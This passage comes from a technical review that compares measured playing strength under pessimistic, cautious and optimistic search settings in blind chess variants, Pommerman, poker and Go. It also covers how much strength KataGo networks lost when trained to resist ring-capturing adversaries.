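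Pessimistic players do not always lose. Parker and colleagues constructed one small game in which the paranoid player wins by an average of 0.25 and another in which the overconfident player wins by the same amount. In the first game, a player can choose between a certain tie and a move that loses to any competent reply. The overconfident player expects a random reply, so it rates the two options equally and picks the losing one half the time.

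The kriegspiel results are also biased because both players used an evaluator that the researchers had designed to reward conservative play, for example by giving credit for protected pieces. The overconfident search was therefore already somewhat cautious, and the matches measure the effect of adding an extreme form of caution to it.

### Small doses in reconnaissance blind chess

A designer would normally increase a program's caution gradually. Clark (2021), in *Deep Synoptic Monte Carlo Planning in Reconnaissance Blind Chess*, tested this in Penumbra, which won the official 2020 reconnaissance blind chess competition against 33 other programs. In this game, players cannot see the opposing pieces, but they may look at one 3 × 3 patch of the board at the start of each turn. A player wins by capturing the king. Penumbra uses a neural network and a Monte Carlo tree search that tracks a sample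 of the positions each player considers possible.

Clark added two settings. The first, called caution, gives the imagined opponent better information. In a chosen percentage of playouts, the search cuts the opponent's list of possible positions to four, always including the true one, which makes it easier for the opponent to punish a risky move. This setting is different from the caution coefficient k.

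The second setting, called paranoia, gives weight φ to the lowest value that the search has seen for a move. The search then explores the move with the highest total of

(1 − φ) × average value + φ × lowest value + exploration bonus

At φ = 0 this is the ordinary rule. Clark tried four levels of each setting and played 250 games for each combination against each of several public programs. The table shows the resulting Elo ratings, with 95% margins.

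| Paranoia | Caution 0% | Caution 10% | Caution 20% | Caution 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1711 ± 19 | 1714 ± 19 | 1707 ± 19 | 1702 ± 19 |
| 10% | 1711 ± 19 | 1705 ± 19 | 1726 ± 19 | 1695 ± 18 |
| 20% | 1688 ± 18 | 1700 ± 19 | 1688 ± 18 | 1670 ± 18 |
| 30% | 1691 ± 18 | 1683 ± 18 | 1681 ± 18 | 1666 ± 18 |

With both settings at 30%, Penumbra lost 45 rating points, plus or minus about 26. Low settings caused no measurable loss. A version using some of both had the highest rating, 1726, but that is only 15 points above the version using neither, and the best of 16 noisy results is probably partly luck.

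Averaging along the rows and columns reduces the noise. The rows average 1709 at both 0% and 10% paranoia, 1687 at 20% and 1680 at 30%. The columns average 1700 or 1701 at 0%, 10% and 20% caution, and 1683 at 30%. If the errors in different cells are independent, the margin of error on a difference between two such averages is about 13 points. A small loss at low settings is still possible, but a loss of 20 points or more is unlikely.

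All the opponents had lower ratings than Penumbra, so the grid mainly shows how caution affects a strong program's ability to beat weaker ones. Worst-case assumptions should hurt results most in these matches, because weak opponents miss the replies that the search guards against. Caution could do less harm against equal opponents.

Another of Clark's results suggests that slightly overestimating the opponent can help. Penumbra can predict a familiar opponent's moves with a part of its network trained on that opponent's games. But it did better against the program StockyInference when it predicted the moves of top-rated players instead. StockyInference's rating was 1474 in those games and 1500 when Penumbra used the part trained on StockyInference's games, each with a margin of 8 points.

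### Calculated risks in Fog of War chess

In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares to which their own pieces can move. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) describes Obscuro, the first program to play the game at a superhuman level. Obscuro, which adjusts its pessimism during play, beat the top-ranked human 16 games to 4.

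At each turn, Obscuro starts from its plan from the previous turn and looks for a better one. For each thing the opponent might know, it calculates a margin, which is how much worse the opponent would do against the new plan than against the old one. A negative margin means the opponent would do better against the new plan. When Obscuro can avoid negative margins, it maximises the smallest margin, which amounts to assuming the opponent is in the most favourable situation. When it cannot, it switches to a less pessimistic rule that averages the shortfalls. Zhang and Sandholm say the switch keeps the program from being too pessimistic in situations it did not anticipate.

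None of their matches isolates the switch, but one tests a related choice. The usual averaging rule gives equal weight to everything the opponent might know. Obscuro bases half of the weight on how likely each case was under its earlier prediction of the opponent's play, a change Zhang and Sandholm made to make it more optimistic. In 10,000 games against a version with equal weights, Obscuro scored 53.3%, a lead of about 23 Elo. The gain is small but well outside the margin of error, and the two programs are both strong and differ only in this weighting.

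Their paper also shows why too much pessimism hurts in this kind of game. Earlier programs for hidden-information chess sometimes assumed that the opponent could see the whole board. Such a program never bluffs, because a bluff cannot work if the opponent sees everything. Obscuro bluffed in one game by capturing a piece with an undefended bishop. The opponent could not rule out that Obscuro's queen was guarding the bishop, so recapturing would have risked the opponent's own queen.

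Good play can also require a gamble. In another position, Obscuro was slightly behind in an endgame and gave up a rook to draw out the enemy king. It could then choose at random between two bishop moves. The opponent could guard against only one of them, and the other would win at once. The sacrifice wins immediately at least half the time against any opponent, but leaves Obscuro far behind if it fails. A search that considered only the worst outcome would reject it. Zhang and Sandholm add that playing on without the sacrifice might be better against a much weaker opponent, who would probably lose the endgame anyway.

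### Pessimistic scenarios in Pommerman

Pessimism was very successful in Pommerman, a video game in which two teams of two players try to knock each other out with bombs on an 11 × 11 board. Each player sees only part of the board. A bomb explodes ten steps after a player places it, so a program has to look at least ten steps ahead to be sure of escaping. Four players with six actions each can produce 1,296 combinations of actions at every step, and the program has only a tenth of a second to choose. A rival program written for speed reached an average search depth of two.

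Osogami and Takahashi's *Real-time tree search with pessimistic scenarios* (2019) solved this by searching normally for one step and then following a single imagined future for at least ten more. In that future, each opponent moves simultaneously to every square it could reach. The rules don't allow this, but it covers many threats without branching. The program then counts the combinations of square and time from which it could still survive to the end of the scenario. It prefers actions that keep this number high for itself and its teammate and low for the opponents.

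Programs that used this method took first and third place in a 2018 competition. Osogami and Takahashi then varied the third-placed program's pessimism level, the number of steps for which the other players spread out in the imagined future. They ran 1,000 matches at each level against the level-0 version.

| Pessimism level | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.9% | – | – |
| 3 | 77.8% | 5.1% | 17.1% |
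| 4 | 73.1% | 4.2% | 22.7% |

If a tie counts as half a point, level 3 scored about 86%, a lead of roughly 320 Elo. Level 4 lost slightly less often but tied more often, as one would expect from a program that has become too passive. Level 4's overall score was about two percentage points lower than level 3's, which could be due to chance.

The size of the gain depends on a weak baseline. At level 0, the program plans as though the other players will stand still. The experiment therefore compares pessimism with a very optimistic assumption and does not include a version that predicts realistic movements over the same ten steps. Such a version might be too slow. The main argument for the method is that an impossible scenario that is quick to compute lets the program detect dangers that a realistic search would not reach in time.

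The scoring rule also avoids the problem that ruined paranoid kriegspiel. Even in a very hostile scenario, some actions leave more escape routes than others, so the program can still rank them. Osogami and Takahashi left out some dangers, such as an opponent kicking a bomb, and chose the pessimism level by playing the program against itself, rather than trying to calculate the true worst case.

Frequent ties between copies of the same program are an unreliable sign of excessive caution in this game. The two pessimistic programs tied 78% and 79% of their matches against themselves, while the fast rival tied 32%. But two programs that used reinforcement learning and no pessimistic scenario tied 81% and 89%.

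### Safe exploitation in poker

None of the experiments on kriegspiel, blind chess, Fog of War chess or Pommerman trained an adversary against the cautious program. Obscuro came closest to facing one in its match against the top human, who could study the first ten games overnight before playing the other ten. The results therefore show how pessimism affects playing strength, but not whether it makes a program harder to exploit. Researchers can measure both in small poker games, where a computer can calculate the best response to a strategy exactly.

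The main technique is restricted Nash response, which Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling introduced in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*. It lets a program exploit a prediction of how the opponent plays while limiting its losses if the prediction is wrong. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes the method as a game with two copies. In one copy, chosen with probability p, the opponent must follow the prediction, and in the other the opponent may play anything. Only the opponent knows which copy is being played, and the program plays an equilibrium strategy for the combined game.

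At p = 0 the result is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and at p = 1 it is a best response to the prediction. *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* (2014) interprets p as the program's confidence in its prediction, so a lower p means more caution.

A short calculation limits the risk. Let v be the value of the original game, G the extra amount that the strategy wins if the prediction is right, and E its exploitability. In the combined game, the strategy earns at least

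p × (v + G) + (1 − p) × (v − E)

and exactly this amount if the free opponent plays a best response. An ordinary equilibrium strategy would guarantee at least v, so the optimal strategy cannot earn less than that. It follows that

E ≤ G × p / (1 − p)

The program can risk no more than its potential gain at p = 0.5, but up to nine times that gain at p = 0.9.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how the restricted response changes with p. Suppose the predicted opponent is the earlier one, who plays rock half the time. If p is below 2/3, the restricted response is the equilibrium strategy, because any gain from exploiting the opponent would carry too much risk. Between 2/3 and 8/9, it never plays scissors and plays paper two-thirds of the time. Above 8/9, it always plays paper.

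The trade-off is much better in poker. In matches of two-player Texas hold'em, Johanson and colleagues found that restricted responses were far more robust than best responses and still exploited the predicted weakness. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) tested a version that looks only a limited distance ahead in Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker game. At p = 0.5, its exploitability rarely reached a tenth of its gain, although the theoretical bound allows the two to be equal. But against opponents who were already close to optimal, exploitability could exceed the gain.

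Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, measured the full trade-off between profit and exploitability. Against a perfectly predicted opponent who calls too often, the restricted response at p = 0.5 earned 46% of the best response's gain with 6% of its exploitability. For every opponent they plotted, exploitability stayed below 0.06 chips a hand up to p = 0.3, compared with a maximum of about 6.1 in this game. The first gains in profit therefore add little exploitability, but further gains add much more as the program approaches a full best response.

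A real player has to learn the prediction during the match. Li and Huang's program tracks how often the opponent takes each action and reacts only when the frequencies differ from equilibrium by more than chance could explain. It then calculates a restricted response and, before playing it, the exact exploitability of that response. If the exploitability exceeds a budget of 0.15 chips a hand, the program tries a lower p. The next table compares this method with others against 24 artificial opponents, with 800 hands per match. The gains come from the last fifth of each match.

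| Method | Average gain per hand | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0 | 0 |
| Restricted response within the budget | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Best response to the prediction in half of hands, equilibrium in the rest | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Best response with perfect knowledge of the opponent | 1.169 | 6.11 |

The budgeted program collected about 18% of the available profit. Switching at random between equilibrium and a best response earned slightly more but was nearly 14 times as exploitable. A best response to a player who is close to equilibrium takes extreme actions for tiny expected gains, and playing it half the time leaves half of that exploitability. The restricted response is a different strategy that already accounts for an opponent who tries to exploit it.

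Li and Huang also tested opponents built to punish the program. One calculated a new best response each time the program changed its strategy. The budgeted program's worst expected loss was 0.063 chips a hand, while a version without the budget lost an average of 1.79. Another opponent played badly to tempt the program into exploiting it, then switched to a best response. Against it, the budgeted program lost 0.009 chips a hand and the unrestricted one lost 1.25. These tests are closer than any of the chess or Pommerman matches to training a new adversary against a finished defence, and this game is small enough for the best response to be computed exactly.

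A fixed budget of 0.15 chips a hand still allows an expected loss of up to 120 chips over 800 hands. Ganzfried and Sandholm's methods for safe exploitation are stricter. They risk only what the opponent has already given away through mistakes, so the player must wait for such mistakes before taking any risk.

Li and Huang's program also has to wait for evidence before it exploits an opponent. If an opponent takes some action 28% of the time where equilibrium play would take it 10% of the time, confirming the difference requires on the order of 1,000 observations of that kind of situation, and 800 hands provide only tens. Of 12 opponents whose play was slightly wrong everywhere, the program began to exploit one within 800 hands and seven within 5,000. Most of what the program gives up by being cautious in a short match is therefore profit it doesn't have time to collect.

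The exact safety check takes about three milliseconds in Leduc hold'em, which has only 288 decision situations. In Fog of War chess, a player can face a billion possible positions in one such situation, according to Zhang and Sandholm. This makes an exact check infeasible there, as it is in Go.

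## Match results in Go, chess and other open-board games

In Go and chess, both players see the whole board, so caution mainly guards against errors in the program's own search and evaluator. The best-known cautious rule in these games, choosing the final move by lower confidence bound, makes programs stronger. Leela Zero, an open-source Go program, adopted it in 2019, and its release notes list the change as an improvement. KataGo's developer put Leela Zero's gain at 100 Elo or more.

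### Why the lower bound wins games

Suppose a search has examined three moves, and the scores beneath each have a standard deviation of 0.2. The uncertainty σ of a move's average score is then 0.2 divided by the square root of its number of visits.

| Move | Visits | Average Q | σ | Q − 5σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.006 | 0.518 |
| B | 200 | 0.60 | 0.014 | 0.529 |
| C | 20 | 0.66 | 0.045 | 0.436 |

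A program that plays the move with the highest average chooses C, which has only 20 visits. A little-searched move can easily come first through luck, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. A program that plays the most-visited move chooses A, even though B has a higher average over 200 visits. This can happen when the search finds late that B is good and runs out of time before B's visits catch up. A program that uses the lower bound with k = 5 chooses B.

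The rule is therefore more cautious than playing the move with the highest average but bolder than playing the most-visited move, the usual choice in programs descended from AlphaZero. Some of the 100 Elo may come from this boldness, which lets the program switch to a better move found late in the search.

In the example, the program plays C if k is below about 2.0, B if k is between 2.0 and 6.4, and A if k is above 6.4. Raising k moves the program from one ordinary rule to the other. KataGo's default settings would exclude C at any k, because C has less than 15% of A's visits.

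Matches between finished programs can't show how the rule affects training. In experiments posted as issue 2411 on Leela Zero's issue tracker, KataGo's developer found that the rule made the program stronger in matches but slowed its progress when used in self-play training. KataGo therefore leaves the rule off in training.

One plausible reason is that a program learns most from good moves it initially rated too low. KataGo's notes on its methods describe several ways to bring such moves into the training games. The program replaces a quarter of the policy's probabilities for the current position with random noise, and it gives extra weight to positions where the search result differed sharply from the policy's prediction. In one position shown in the notes, the policy gave the correct move a probability of only 0.008%. A rule that avoids little-tested moves works against these methods,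 so training a program with that rule from the start could produce a weaker evaluator.

### Giving doubtful scores less weight

KataGo's search counts a doubtful score as a fraction of a playout and a very reliable one as more than a full playout. Suppose a move leads to a quiet position that the evaluator scores at 0.50 and an unsettled fight that it scores at 0.80. If the predicted error is four times as large for the fight, the quiet position gets about four times the weight, and the average falls from 0.65 to 0.56. If the evaluator instead scores the fight at 0.20, the same weighting raises the average from 0.35 to 0.44, whereas a penalty for uncertainty would lower the average in both cases.

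The network learns to predict its error by comparing its evaluation with the search's values over the next several turns. Nearer turns count more, and the average distance is about six turns on a full-size board. According to KataGo's notes, the predicted error is low in calm positions, rises sharply when a fight breaks out, and falls again when the fight is settled. But the target comes from KataGo's own search, so if the later searches repeat the evaluator's mistake, the network has no error to learn from.

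KataGo's developer introduced this weighting in 2021 together with a second change, which makes the search explore more widely when the scores beneath a position vary a lot. The new version was about 75 Elo stronger than the previous release. Tuning the old version's exploration constant could have gained about 25 Elo of that, which leaves about 50 for the two changes together. The published figures do not separate their effects, and the second change is not really a form of caution.

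A third method corrects errors that recur across the tree. KataGo groups positions that share the last two move locations and the local pattern of stones around the latest move. When deeper search shows that the evaluator rated positions in a group too high, KataGo lowers its evaluations of other positions in that group, and it raises them when the ratings were too low. It applies 35% of the average error, so if the evaluations in a group have been 0.20 too high on average, the correction is 0.07.

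This correction gained 30 to 60 Elo. Unlike a visit-based confidence bound, it can deal with a mistake that the evaluator makes in many branches, but only if at least one branch reaches the point where the mistake becomes visible. In the ring attack, the search often doesn't find the capture in any branch, so there is no detected error to pass on to other branches.

### Optimism about where to look

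KataGo also gained strength from optimism rather than caution. Its optimistic policy suggests moves on the assumption that the player to move is about to do unexpectedly well. KataGo trains this policy on the same games as the ordinary one but gives most of the weight to positions where the player's prospects soon turned out much better than the network had predicted.

The formula measures the surprise, z, in units of the network's own predicted error, and the weight is

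1 / (1 + exp(−3 × (z − 1.5)))

KataGo calculates this once for the chance of winning and once for the score in points, adds the two, and caps the total at 1. A result that matches both predictions gets a weight of about 0.02. If the result matches one prediction but differs from the other by 1.5 times the predicted error, the weight rises to about 0.5. At 3 times the predicted error, it rises to almost 1.

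Using the optimistic policy during search gained 40 to 90 Elo, depending on other settings, which corresponds to an expected score of 56% to 63%. KataGo's developer does not know exactly why it works but offers several explanations. The policy may lead the search to surprising tactics that the network missed. It may also reduce the time the search spends on pointless delaying moves, which losing players make more often than players who are about to get a good result. Finally, to find out whether a tactic works, the search has to examine the line in which both sides fight back, even if one side should give way in a real game.

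KataGo's search applies the optimistic policy to both players, so it also searches harder for replies that would turn out unexpectedly well for the opponent. A careful player would do the same before committing to a plan. Optimism about which moves to examine is therefore compatible with caution about which move to play, and KataGo gains strength from both. As of June 2023, its developer had kept the optimistic policy out of self-play because of concern that the bias might reinforce itself.

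### Mixing averages with minimax values

Outside Go, Lanctot, Winands and colleagues (2014), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Heuristic Evaluations using Implicit Minimax Backups*, tested a search that gives some weight to the best reply. Their programs did not use neural networks. Each playout continued from the edge of the tree with partly random moves, and the search averaged the results. A separate hand-written evaluator also scored positions, and the search passed those scores up the tree by minimax, taking the best value for whichever player was to move. To decide where to search next, the program used

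(1 − α) × average result + α × minimax value

plus the usual exploration bonus. Suppose results range from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. One move has an average of 0.5 but a minimax value of −0.5, because a single reply refutes it. Another has an average of 0.3 and a minimax value of 0.2. With α = 0 the search prefers the first move. With α = 0.4 the totals are 0.10 and 0.26, so it prefers the second.

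Lanctot and colleagues played about 1,000 games for each setting. In Kalah, a seed-sowing game, the mixed search had a clear advantage for α between 0.1 and 0.5. In Breakthrough, a game in which players race to get a piece across a chessboard, it was stronger for α between 0.1 and 0.6, at both one and five seconds per move. Above 0.6, the search behaved much like plain minimax and followed the evaluator too greedily. The method also strengthened a program for Lines of Action, a game in which players try to connect all their pieces.

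The largest gains came against weaker versions of the Breakthrough program. With α = 0.4, the mixed search won 82.3% of games against a version that ran every playout to the end of the game. That opponent lacked the evaluator, so the result partly measures the value of having one. In a fairer comparison, both programs stopped their playouts after 20 moves and used the evaluator to score the final position. The mixed search won 87.2% of those games, a lead of about 330 Elo.

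These results look very different from those for Penumbra, the blind chess program, which lost strength when Clark gave 20% or 30% of the weight to the lowest value found, however unlikely that value was. Minimax, by contrast, assumes that both players choose well, so it can raise a move's value when the program has one excellent continuation among many poor ones. Partly random playouts also include many mistakes that neither player would make, so minimax has more to correct than in a program with a good neural network.

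Before starting KataGo, its developer saw some promise in the same idea, concluding in late 2018 that Monte Carlo search "can maybe be improved by making it more minimax-like". This appears in the notes for GoNN, the developer's project for experiments with Go networks.

Lanctot and colleagues' programs all kept track of proven results as well. Once the search had proved that a move won or lost, it used that result instead of an estimate. This feature took almost no time and never made play worse, so the researchers left it on throughout. Worst-case reasoning therefore does not weaken play when the search can prove the worst case.

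### Tests against an exact solver

A match between two programs cannot show whether both make the same mistake. Husna and Müller's endgame puzzles avoid this problem because an exact solver can identify the winning moves. In the original 22 puzzles, White can win by half a point but usually has only one or two winning moves. Husna and Müller found that KataGo's strong network picked a winning move 58% of the time without search and 74% with 100 visits. A much weaker network did so 40% and 44% of the time.

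As the search increased in steps to 102,400 visits, the weak network kept improving, to about 60% on the hardest puzzles. The strong network improved at first and then got worse. The set has only 22 puzzles, so each is worth 4.5 percentage points and a few changed answers can cause a visible decline. Even so, a longer search clearly did not remove the strong network's errors.

In one puzzle, which KataGo never solved, the only winning move gained and then lost favour as the search went on. After 25,600 visits, almost all further visits went to a losing move. The win rates and lower bounds of all the moves stayed below 0.4, so KataGo never rated the position as a win. A larger k would probably have made it even less likely to choose the winning move, because that move had few visits and therefore a wide margin of uncertainty, and so would have received the largest penalty.

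KataGo did better on easier positions taken from perfect play, where the strong network chose a winning move 98.3% of the time with 100 visits. But when it played whole games from such positions against the solver, with 500 visits a move, it kept the win in only 90.8% of them. Small error rates add up over a game. A program with an independent 98.3% chance of being right on each move has about a 90% chance of getting six moves in a row right.

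Husna and Müller also tested positions where, by a measure from combinatorial game theory, one move gains more than any other. In 125 such positions from the perfect games, the strong KataGo network with 100 visits found a winning move 97.6% of the time but the most valuable one only 85% of the time. In another 345 positions, it found a winning move every time and the most valuable one 74% of the time, so KataGo often gives up points it does not need for the win.

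Those points would matter if KataGo had misjudged another part of the board. The most valuable move also wins in all of these positions, so choosing it would have increased the program's lead and still won the game. This kind of caution may not reduce playing strength, at least where the program can identify the move. However, the experiments varied the network and the number of visits, and did not test a program that prefers the most valuable move.

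### What risk-averse planning gives up on average

It is easier to see what risk aversion sacrifices in planning problems with random outcomes. In *Beyond Expected Values*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built two versions of Monte Carlo tree search that optimise conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst outcomes. The planner sets τ, the fraction of outcomes to consider. At τ = 0.1 it averages only the worst tenth, and at τ = 1 it uses the ordinary average.

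A planner that maximizes CVaR can get a lower average payoff. Suppose it must choose between a certain payoff of 5 and an even chance of 12 or 0. The gamble averages 6, and its CVaR is 0 for τ up to 0.5 and 12 × (τ − 0.5) / τ above that. If τ is below about 0.86, the planner takes the certain 5 and gives up 1 on average.

An ordinary search stores only the average result for each action. Trinh and colleagues' two searches also store the spread of results, one using a fixed grid of values and the other a set of values that adapts to the results. They tested both on five tasks with a single decision-maker, including a road network where the fast route carries a small risk of a crash, a maze with a guarded short cut, and a betting game with a risk of bankruptcy. Both searches improved the worst outcomes and led to fewer disasters. Trinh and colleagues write that ordinary searches "remain competitive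 on expected return".

The researchers designed each task to offer a choice between a safe option with a modest reward and a risky one with a higher average reward. A risk-averse planner that works as intended will therefore tend to give up some average reward. The results show that the method avoids disasters when such a choice exists, but not how often a similar choice arises in a board game.

A planner that applies caution at every step is also more cautious overall than τ suggests. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with an even chance of going well or badly, and τ = 0.5. At each step the planner averages only the worse half of the outcomes, so it values the whole plan as if all ten steps went badly, which has a probability of about 1 in 1,000. Trinh and colleagues note that their search target differs from the CVaR of the total return, which they used to judge the results. A lower bound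 applied only to the final choice of move does not compound this way.

Go has no element of chance, and the scores beneath a move vary because the evaluator rates each line differently. A search that averaged only the worst of those scores would give lower scores to complicated fights, including ones the program should win.

### Contempt in chess

A chess program that assumes its opponent is as strong as itself may settle for draws in games it could win against a weaker player. Contempt is a setting that makes a program avoid draws against weaker players. Earlier versions of Stockfish, a leading chess program, had this setting, but its developers later removed it. In its simplest form, contempt scores a draw as slightly worse than an even position. If the penalty is 0.2 pawns, a program that rates its position at −0.1 will play on when it could force a draw. This slightly lowers its expected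 result against an equal opponent, but a weaker one may make enough mistakes to offset the loss.

Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) has a more elaborate version that adjusts the engine's estimated chances of a win, draw and loss. According to a reply to Werewolf (2024) in the chess programming forum thread *Search Question*, the setting makes Lc0 choose objectively inferior moves that win more often against weaker players.

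Lc0 uses contempt, a setting for its assumed rating advantage, in games where it starts without one of its pieces. A program that assumes perfect replies has little basis for choosing a move in such a position, because nearly every move loses. Lc0's update on these games, revised in February 2024, gives a contempt setting of 450 for the version that plays without a knight. A real rating lead of 450 points would give an expected score of about 93% from an even start.

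That version had played over 1,800 games in almost three months. The next table gives its estimated strength against strong human players, on the international chess federation's scale where available. The times are minutes for the whole game plus seconds added per move.

| Time for each player | Games | Estimated rating |
|---|---|---|
| 5 min + 5 s or longer | about 200 | 2630 |
| 3 min + 2 s to 5 min + 3 s | about 140 | 2700 |
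| 1 min + 1 s | about 180 | too high for the human scale |

In the fastest games, Lc0 won 178, drew two and lost none against players with an average online rating of 2560. Under the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a rating advantage of about 900 points. The estimates for the slower games are rougher because few opponents were rated above 2500. Lc0 did better in faster games because extra time helps the weaker player more, so the results depend heavily on human mistakes.

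Lc0's update does not compare the same program with contempt switched off, so these figures don't show how many points the setting adds. A program as strong as Lc0 would win many games without a knight even if its search assumed an equal opponent. That assumption should lose the most points in odds games and the fewest between equal programs, where contempt wrongly treats the opponent as weaker.

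### Correcting noise and adding a margin of safety

The settings that raise strength mostly correct errors in the program's estimates. One sign of such a correction is that it disappears along with the noise as the search grows. In the earlier example, the lower bound with k = 5 takes 0.032 off a move with 1,000 visits but only 0.001 off a move with a million. KataGo's adjustments for recurring errors and doubtful scores do not always shrink with more search, but they can raise a move's value as well as lower it.

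A margin of safety remains even when the estimate is accurate. A planner that optimises CVaR with τ below 1 will reject a good gamble however accurate its odds are, and Penumbra's paranoia setting gives weight to the worst score however long the program searches. Such margins have a poorer record in matches. The main exception is Pommerman, but there the pessimistic program played against a version that assumed the other players would stand still. The 100 Elo that KataGo gains from its lower bound is therefore weak evidence that a program could allow for its evaluator's errors without losing playing strength.

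Nobody appears to have published measurements of how playing strength changes across the full range of k for a strong Go or chess program. KataGo's developer gave one figure for the effect of turning the rule on. The closest substitutes are Lanctot and colleagues' results for different values of α and Clark's grid for Penumbra, but both vary a different kind of setting from k.

Even a full curve of playing strength against k for KataGo's present rule would show little about how much strength is lost in exchange for robustness. The rule's σ shrinks with the number of visits, so a very large k mostly selects the most-visited move, with some preference for moves whose scores vary less. Strength would probably rise with k at first, then fall to near the level of always playing the most-visited move and stay there. To measure how much strength is lost by guarding against a mistaken evaluator,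 a developer would need a σ that includes the evaluator's own error and a long match at each k. A good chance of detecting a loss of 10 Elo requires about 9,500 games, so testing ten values of k would take about 95,000.

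## The strength lost by Go networks trained against attacks

Tseng and colleagues put one KataGo network through nine rounds of training to resist attacks. The resulting network, v9, was more than 100 Elo weaker than the original. New adversaries could still beat it, though most of them failed when it searched deeply.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The starting network, v0, was the 2022 KataGo network that Wang and colleagues had attacked, and its first opponent was their ring-capturing adversary. In each round, Tseng and colleagues trained the network against a frozen copy of the latest adversary until its win rate stopped rising. They then trained the adversary against a frozen copy of the improved network. The last adversary, a9, came after v9, so no network trained against it.

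The network learned to handle the attack by playing 18% of its training games against the adversary. It played the other 82% against itself to preserve its general skill.

With 256 visits, each new defended network soon beat the previous adversary in more than 95% of games, though it rarely reached 100%. It also kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds, because its training data still included games against them.

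All nine adversaries still captured a ring of stones, but the group inside it changed from a small living group in the first round to a very large one in the second and a compact diamond in the last. A person who can defend against one of these attacks can almost certainly defend against all of them, but the networks' defenses carried over much less well from one version to the next.

Finding attacks took far more computation than defending against them. The nine defences took 282 GPU-days (days of running one V100 graphics processor), and the nine adversaries took 5,114. In the fourth round, the defence took 8 GPU-days and the adversary 1,195. To limit computation, the researchers stopped several attacks early. The adversaries in rounds 5 to 8 never trained against a network with more than 64 visits, and three of them did badly even against 16 visits. Some of the defences therefore had only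 a weak attack to train against.

### How much strength v9 lost

At 4,096 visits each, v9 lost 66% of its games to v0, a gap of about 115 Elo. A second estimate, based on games at several levels of search, is 107 Elo. At 4,096 visits, v9 is still far stronger than any human.

More search could make up for the loss. According to KataGo's training site, each doubling of speed may be worth around 150 to 250 Elo, so v9 would need roughly 1.3 to 1.7 times as much search to match v0. That rule of thumb comes from games with several hundred playouts per move. Extra search usually adds less strength at higher counts, so the true factor at 4,096 visits may be larger.

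The adversarial games may not account for the whole gap, because Tseng and colleagues also simplified the rest of the training. They trained v9 on only one set of rules, whereas KataGo normally learns several, and they switched off handicap games, random changes to the compensation points, games that branch off from earlier ones, and several other features of KataGo's self-play. Some of these features expose a network to a wider range of positions, so removing them could weaken it even without an adversary. But the test matches used the rules v9 had trained on, which may have helped it.

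The researchers could have separated these effects with a control network, made by training v0 on self-play alone for the same number of extra steps and with the same features switched off. The difference in strength between that network and v9 would be the loss due to the adversarial games. That loss could be smaller than 115 Elo if the missing features caused some of the drop, or larger if the extra self-play would have made v0 stronger.

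A pilot experiment shows that too many adversarial games can weaken a network. Tseng and colleagues trained v0 on ten mixtures of existing games, with 25% to 99% of the data from self-play. With 80% self-play or less, the network often did much worse against a frozen copy of v0. With 95% or more, it learned to beat the adversary more slowly. They chose 90%, which gave rapid progress against the adversary without an apparent loss of general strength.

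These percentages are shares of the training data rather than of the games. A self-play game provides twice as much data because the network learns from both players' moves instead of only its own. When the network plays 82% of its games against itself, about 90% of its data therefore comes from self-play. The 80% level in the pilot means that about two-thirds of the games were self-play.

It is unclear why the chosen mixture looked safe in the pilot while v9 lost more than 100 Elo, but two explanations fit the published results. The pilot ran for 25 million training steps and the nine rounds for 256 million, so a small loss could have built up. The pilot also took its self-play data from KataGo's official run, which still used the features that v9's training left out.

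### What v9 gained in return

To test v9, Tseng and colleagues trained two new adversaries without access to the networks from earlier rounds. One started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet discovered the ring attack. This new adversary leaves many of its own stones in atari, where the opponent could capture them on the next move, while it prepares to capture a ring. The other started from the finished ring-capturing adversary and stalls by passing at the start of the game. The table shows how often each adversary won, by the number of visits its victim used.

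| Victim | Adversary | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v0 | Original | – | 97% | – |
| v9 | Atari | 81% | 4% | – |
| v9 | Stalling | 91% | 5% | – |
| v9 | a9 | – | 59% | 42% |

The training gave v9 little protection when v9 searched only briefly. After 500 GPU-days of its own training, less than the original adversary had needed to learn to beat v0, the atari adversary was winning over 60% of games against v9 at 256 visits. The new adversaries used slightly more visits than v9 in these tests (600 to 512), but this does not explain their success, because the stalling adversary did equally well with 64 visits and the atari adversary won 13% of games with no search.

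At 4,096 visits, v9 held up far better against the two new adversaries than v0 had against the original one. The new adversaries' progress had levelled off by the end of training, but more training might still have produced a stronger attack. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that also worked against deep search.

The results for a9 show that v9 still has weaknesses that deep search does not remove. This adversary trained only against networks using up to 512 visits, yet it won 42% of games when v9 used 65,536 visits. It started with what the eight previous adversaries had learned against earlier versions of the same network. Including that earlier training, a9 took 7,337 GPU-days, compared with 2,223 for the original adversary, 2,434 for the stalling one and 1,401 for the atari one.

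An attacker who had only the finished v9 would be closer to the position of the two weaker adversaries. It is unknown whether such an attacker could match a9 with the same total budget.

### KataGo's official training

KataGo's developer has used far fewer adversarial games. In December 2022, the official training run began playing 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the ring attack. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found more versions of the attack. Each of these games provides more useful data than a game against the adversary from an empty board, but someone has to choose the positions.

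At a 0.08% share, training on the unusual positions displaces the equivalent of only about seven hours of normal self-play in a year. It could also affect how the network judges normal positions, but at this share any effect is likely to be small.

The next table shows how successive KataGo networks did against ring-capturing adversaries trained to beat them. Wang and colleagues trained the first two adversaries, and Tseng and colleagues trained the others.

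| KataGo network | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the defence | 97% | – |
| May 2023 | 47% | – |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% |

The adversaries differed in how they trained and where they started, so the rise after May 2023 does not mean that KataGo became easier to beat. For example, the adversary in the last row also won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, more than the adversary trained specifically for that network.

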